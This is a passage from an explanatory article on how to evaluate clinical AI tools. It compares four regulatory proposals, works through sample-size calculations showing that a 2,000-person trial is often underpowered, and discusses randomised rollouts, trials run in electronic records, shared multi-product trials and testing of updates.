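- Phase 2, after clearance: a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres measures patient outcomes, with planned analyses of subgroups.

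They don't say that the phase 2 trial must be randomised, although their comparison with drug approval suggests that they mean it to be. They don't say which devices could skip the trial either. If every device on their list of 1,357 had its own trial, phase 2 would need 2.7 million participants, many of them in trials of software that sharpens scans or measures organs.

The Health Foundation, an independent British charity, is most concerned with speed. Its *Building new approaches to testing innovation that could transform health and care* describes existing evaluation as often too slow, too expensive and too poor in quality to guide decisions while a tool is spreading. The charity wants to develop methods for rapid evaluation on a mass scale and feed the results back to the people using the tools. In *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality*, Ereira (2026) describes the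 charity's work on this with other organisations.

The foundation has started with scribes. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) introduces the first findings of a rapid NHS evaluation, published in February while general practices, outpatient clinics and emergency departments were already adopting the tools. Working quickly can limit what an evaluation covers. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026) describes a ten-month NHS evaluation in which the researchers had no time to interview patients. The hospitals also installed the software late, so the researchers couldn't study how staff used it.

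The four proposals overlap partly because some of them share authors. Wiens co-wrote the report by Angus and colleagues, as did Leo Anthony Celi, one of Abulibdeh's co-authors. The proposals differ most on what has to happen before a tool reaches patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues would make clearance depend on new evidence, while Angus and colleagues and the Health Foundation mostly want to learn faster once a tool is in use.

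### Are 2,000 people enough?

Abulibdeh and colleagues justify their figure of 500 by noting that 73.5% of the trials they found were smaller. This shows how far companies would have to improve on current practice, but not what a study of 500 people can detect. If none of the 500 suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167. Abulibdeh and colleagues also say that 2,000 people would be enough to detect differences in patient outcomes and that this number reflects the standard for new drugs, but they give no calculation. The FDA has no fixed number for drug trials, and companies choose a trial's size based on the effect they expect.

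For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death, the approximate number of patients needed in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients who die without the tool and p₂ is the share who die with it. The 7.85 comes from the usual choices of 80% power and 5% significance. Suppose an alert cuts deaths among high-risk patients from 10% to 9%. Then

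n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0819) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 13,500

The trial needs about 27,000 patients in total. With 2,000, it would have only about a 12% chance of a significant result, even though the alert saves one patient in every 100. A hospital could learn almost nothing from a null result in the smaller trial.

| Patients who have the outcome without the tool | Lowest rate with the tool that needs more than 1,000 per arm to detect | Patients per arm to detect a fall of one tenth |
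| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | About 44% | 1,600 |
| 20% | About 15% | 6,000 |
| 10% | About 6.5% | 13,500 |
| 2% | About 0.6% | 73,000 |

A trial with 1,000 patients per arm can reliably detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 6.5%, which would be a remarkably large effect for software. The Taiwanese ECG alert, which has the best mortality result of any tool so far, cut deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%. A trial of 2,000 people is also far too small for rare outcomes. If MASAI had been that size, it would probably have recorded about two interval cancers in each group.

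The planned subgroup analyses would be weaker still. If one in ten participants belongs to a minority group, each arm has 100 of them, and the trial could reliably detect a fall in their death rate from 10% only if the rate dropped to about 1%. Randomising wards or clinics instead of patients also increases the number of patients needed. With 100 patients per cluster and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the required sample rises from 27,000 to about 80,000.

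For other tools, 2,000 people is more than necessary. Therabot's trial found a clear effect on depression with 210 people, because a symptom score gives more information per patient than a count of deaths. The UCLA trial measured time savings with 238 doctors. A fixed minimum would therefore be too high for some tools and too low for others. It could also encourage bad trials, since a company could enrol exactly 2,000 people, find no significant difference in deaths and announce that its product had met the standard and was safe. A better rule would require the company to state the smallest benefit that would make the tool worth using, or the largest harm that would be acceptable, and then run a trial big enough to detect it.

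Small trials can still be useful when combined. Fourteen trials of 2,000 people each would together have enough patients to detect the fall from 10% to 9%, if they tested similar tools and measured deaths the same way.

### Randomising the rollout

A health system that buys a tool for 24 hospitals can turn the rollout into a stepped-wedge trial at little extra cost by randomizing the order in which hospitals receive it. Otherwise, the most eager or best-staffed hospitals tend to go first, and nobody can separate the tool's effect from the effect of existing differences between the hospitals.

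The usual objection is that hospitals miss their start dates. Angus and colleagues suggest a batched version that handles delays better. The first eight hospitals to be ready join the trial together and switch the tool on in random order. Some months later, the next eight form a second batch with its own random order, and researchers combine the batches' results at the end. A hospital whose software is installed late moves to a later batch without holding up the others. Late installation disrupted the NHS chest evaluation, so this design might have suited it.

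Managers also need to agree beforehand what result would make them stop the rollout, and to sign a contract that lets them.

### Trials inside electronic records

The record system can run much of a trial. It identifies patients who qualify and randomly assigns each one to have the tool's output shown or hidden. Months later, researchers count deaths or readmissions from data that the hospital collects anyway. An extra patient costs almost nothing, so trials with tens of thousands of people become realistic. If 20 hospitals admit 20,000 patients a year each and the alert applies to a tenth of them, they would enroll 27,000 patients in about eight months.

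Hospitals can also use this method for small questions. NYU Langone Health in New York completed ten such randomised tests in a year, on topics such as phone calls to patients after discharge. For AI, the most useful test may compare two ways of delivering the same prediction. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* classifies 10 of 14 trials of prediction and decision-support tools as positive. In the other four, the tool often interrupted clinicians with an alert that they had to answer. Four trials are too few to prove that the interruptions caused the weaker results, but a hospital could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to the interrupting alert or to a quieter display.

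However, a hospital's records may miss a patient's death at home or admission to a different hospital. Some tools also change the records that researchers use to judge them. If an AI scribe records more diagnoses, its patients will look sicker on paper, and a comparison that adjusts for illness could make the scribe's results look better than they are. Researchers could avoid that problem by using deaths from a national register, or by recording and checking a sample of consultations themselves.

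Requiring consent can also make an otherwise cheap trial expensive. Angus and colleagues report that some institutions treat the evaluation of a new AI tool as quality improvement, which needs no research ethics review, while others treat it as research. Under the stricter view, a hospital can switch on an untested alert for every patient without asking anyone, but may need each patient's consent to switch it on for a random half. Some ethical oversight makes sense in both cases, but if only trials are subject to it, hospitals have a reason not to find out whether the alert works.

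### One trial for several products

A single trial could test similar tools from several companies, as EDITH will, and the companies could share the cost. If ten companies split a $14 million trial, each would pay $1.4 million, and none could profit from a rival's evidence without contributing.

A shared control group also reduces the number of patients needed. Three separate trials of alerts, each with 13,500 patients per arm, would need 81,000 patients, while a single trial with three alerts and one control group would need 54,000. Such trials can be fast. RECOVERY, a British trial of several Covid-19 treatments, found within about three months of enrolling its first patient that a cheap steroid saved lives. It was helped by a common disease and an outcome that was clear within 28 days, a combination that breast screening lacks.

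The main danger of testing a class of tools is that a good average can hide a bad product. At Duke, one scribe saved about three minutes a day more than another, and two sepsis models can differ much more than those scribes did. A shared trial should therefore be large enough to detect at least large differences between products. A company that enters the market later could show that its product performs as well as the tested ones on a common set of unseen cases, and then join the next round. That would be a stronger test than 510(k) clearance based on comparison with a device that has never been in a trial.

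### When an update needs a new trial

Repeating a whole trial for every update would be unreasonable, but accepting every update without a check would defeat the purpose of the original trial. A sensible first step is to run the old and new versions on the same patients. Suppose they give the same advice for 9,700 of 10,000 patients. Only the other 300 could get different care, and a panel of doctors can review all 300 cases in a few weeks. If staff follow the advice 30% of the time, the update changes the care of about 90 patients, or fewer than 1%. The old trial then remains a good guide, unless the panel finds serious errors among the 300.

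If the new version changes the advice for 2,000 patients, or does a job the old one didn't, the old result is much less relevant and a new randomised comparison is worthwhile. Hospitals can compare the two versions with each other, so nobody has to give up the tool. Side-by-side tests can also miss changes in doctors' behaviour. A new version may give the same advice in more confident language, and doctors may stop questioning it.

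A hospital that tests an update should count only the predictions made before staff began to act. A follow-up analysis cited in *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* suggests that some of the apparent accuracy of Epic's sepsis model came from suspicions that doctors already had.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to number every version strictly and agree in advance which changes will trigger new testing. They also suggest that hospitals keep a list of approved AI tools, as they do for medicines. The list would be most useful if it named the version the hospital had tested.

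### What four kinds of tool would need

According to LSE, most health systems cannot say what they want their investment in AI to achieve. A hospital has to decide this before it can choose a trial. For an AI scribe meant to save time, a trial with a few hundred clinicians and randomised start dates is enough, provided the hospital also checks the notes against recordings. If the scribe also suggests diagnoses, the hospital should test that function as decision support.

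A shared trial like EDITH makes sense for software that reads images and changes who gets a diagnosis, with follow-up long enough to count missed disease and overdiagnosis. Software that only measures an organ's volume needs an accuracy study. The case for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes is strongest for risk alerts, because accurate alerts have often failed to help patients, and because hospitals can run the trial inside their record systems.

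An autonomous agent would act without a clinician's approval, for example by adjusting a patient's blood pressure medicine. The argument for testing before launch is strongest here because nobody could catch a mistake before it reached the patient. Angus and colleagues note that such software can do too many things to fit rules based on a single intended use, and mention that US states could one day license agents as digital physicians. An examination would test the agent's knowledge, but the Oxford study showed that such tests can reveal little about what happens when the public uses a model.

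Testing the agent on one task at a time is more practical. Suppose 1% of patients come to serious harm when doctors adjust the medicine, and the health system would accept at most half a percentage point more with the agent. A non-inferiority trial would need about 6,200 patients in each arm, six times as many as the phase 2 minimum would provide. A smaller study could come first, in which doctors approve each change, to show how often they overrule the agent.

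None of the four proposals gives separate rules for each of these tools, so many entries below apply a proposal's general principles to a particular case.

| Proposal | Scribe | Image reader | Risk alert | Autonomous agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiens and Goldenberg | Effects on patients and on doctors' reasoning, as well as on workload | Prospective study, ideally randomised, of doctors using it | Study design that separates the alert's effect from other changes | Prospective study, ideally randomised, then monitoring |
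| Angus and colleagues | Quick randomised comparisons that check safety as well as efficiency | Tests before launch, then evidence of benefit in different settings | Randomised rollout, or careful analysis of trends before and after | New methods of evaluation, possibly a licence |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | No phases if it isn't a medical device, but registration of any study | All three phases, with 500 and then 2,000 people | All three phases if it is a medical device | All three phases if it is a medical device |
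| Health Foundation | Rapid evaluation during rollout, already under way in the NHS | Rapid evaluation in use, with feedback to staff | Rapid evaluation in use, with feedback to staff | Rapid evaluation in use, with no separate test before launch |
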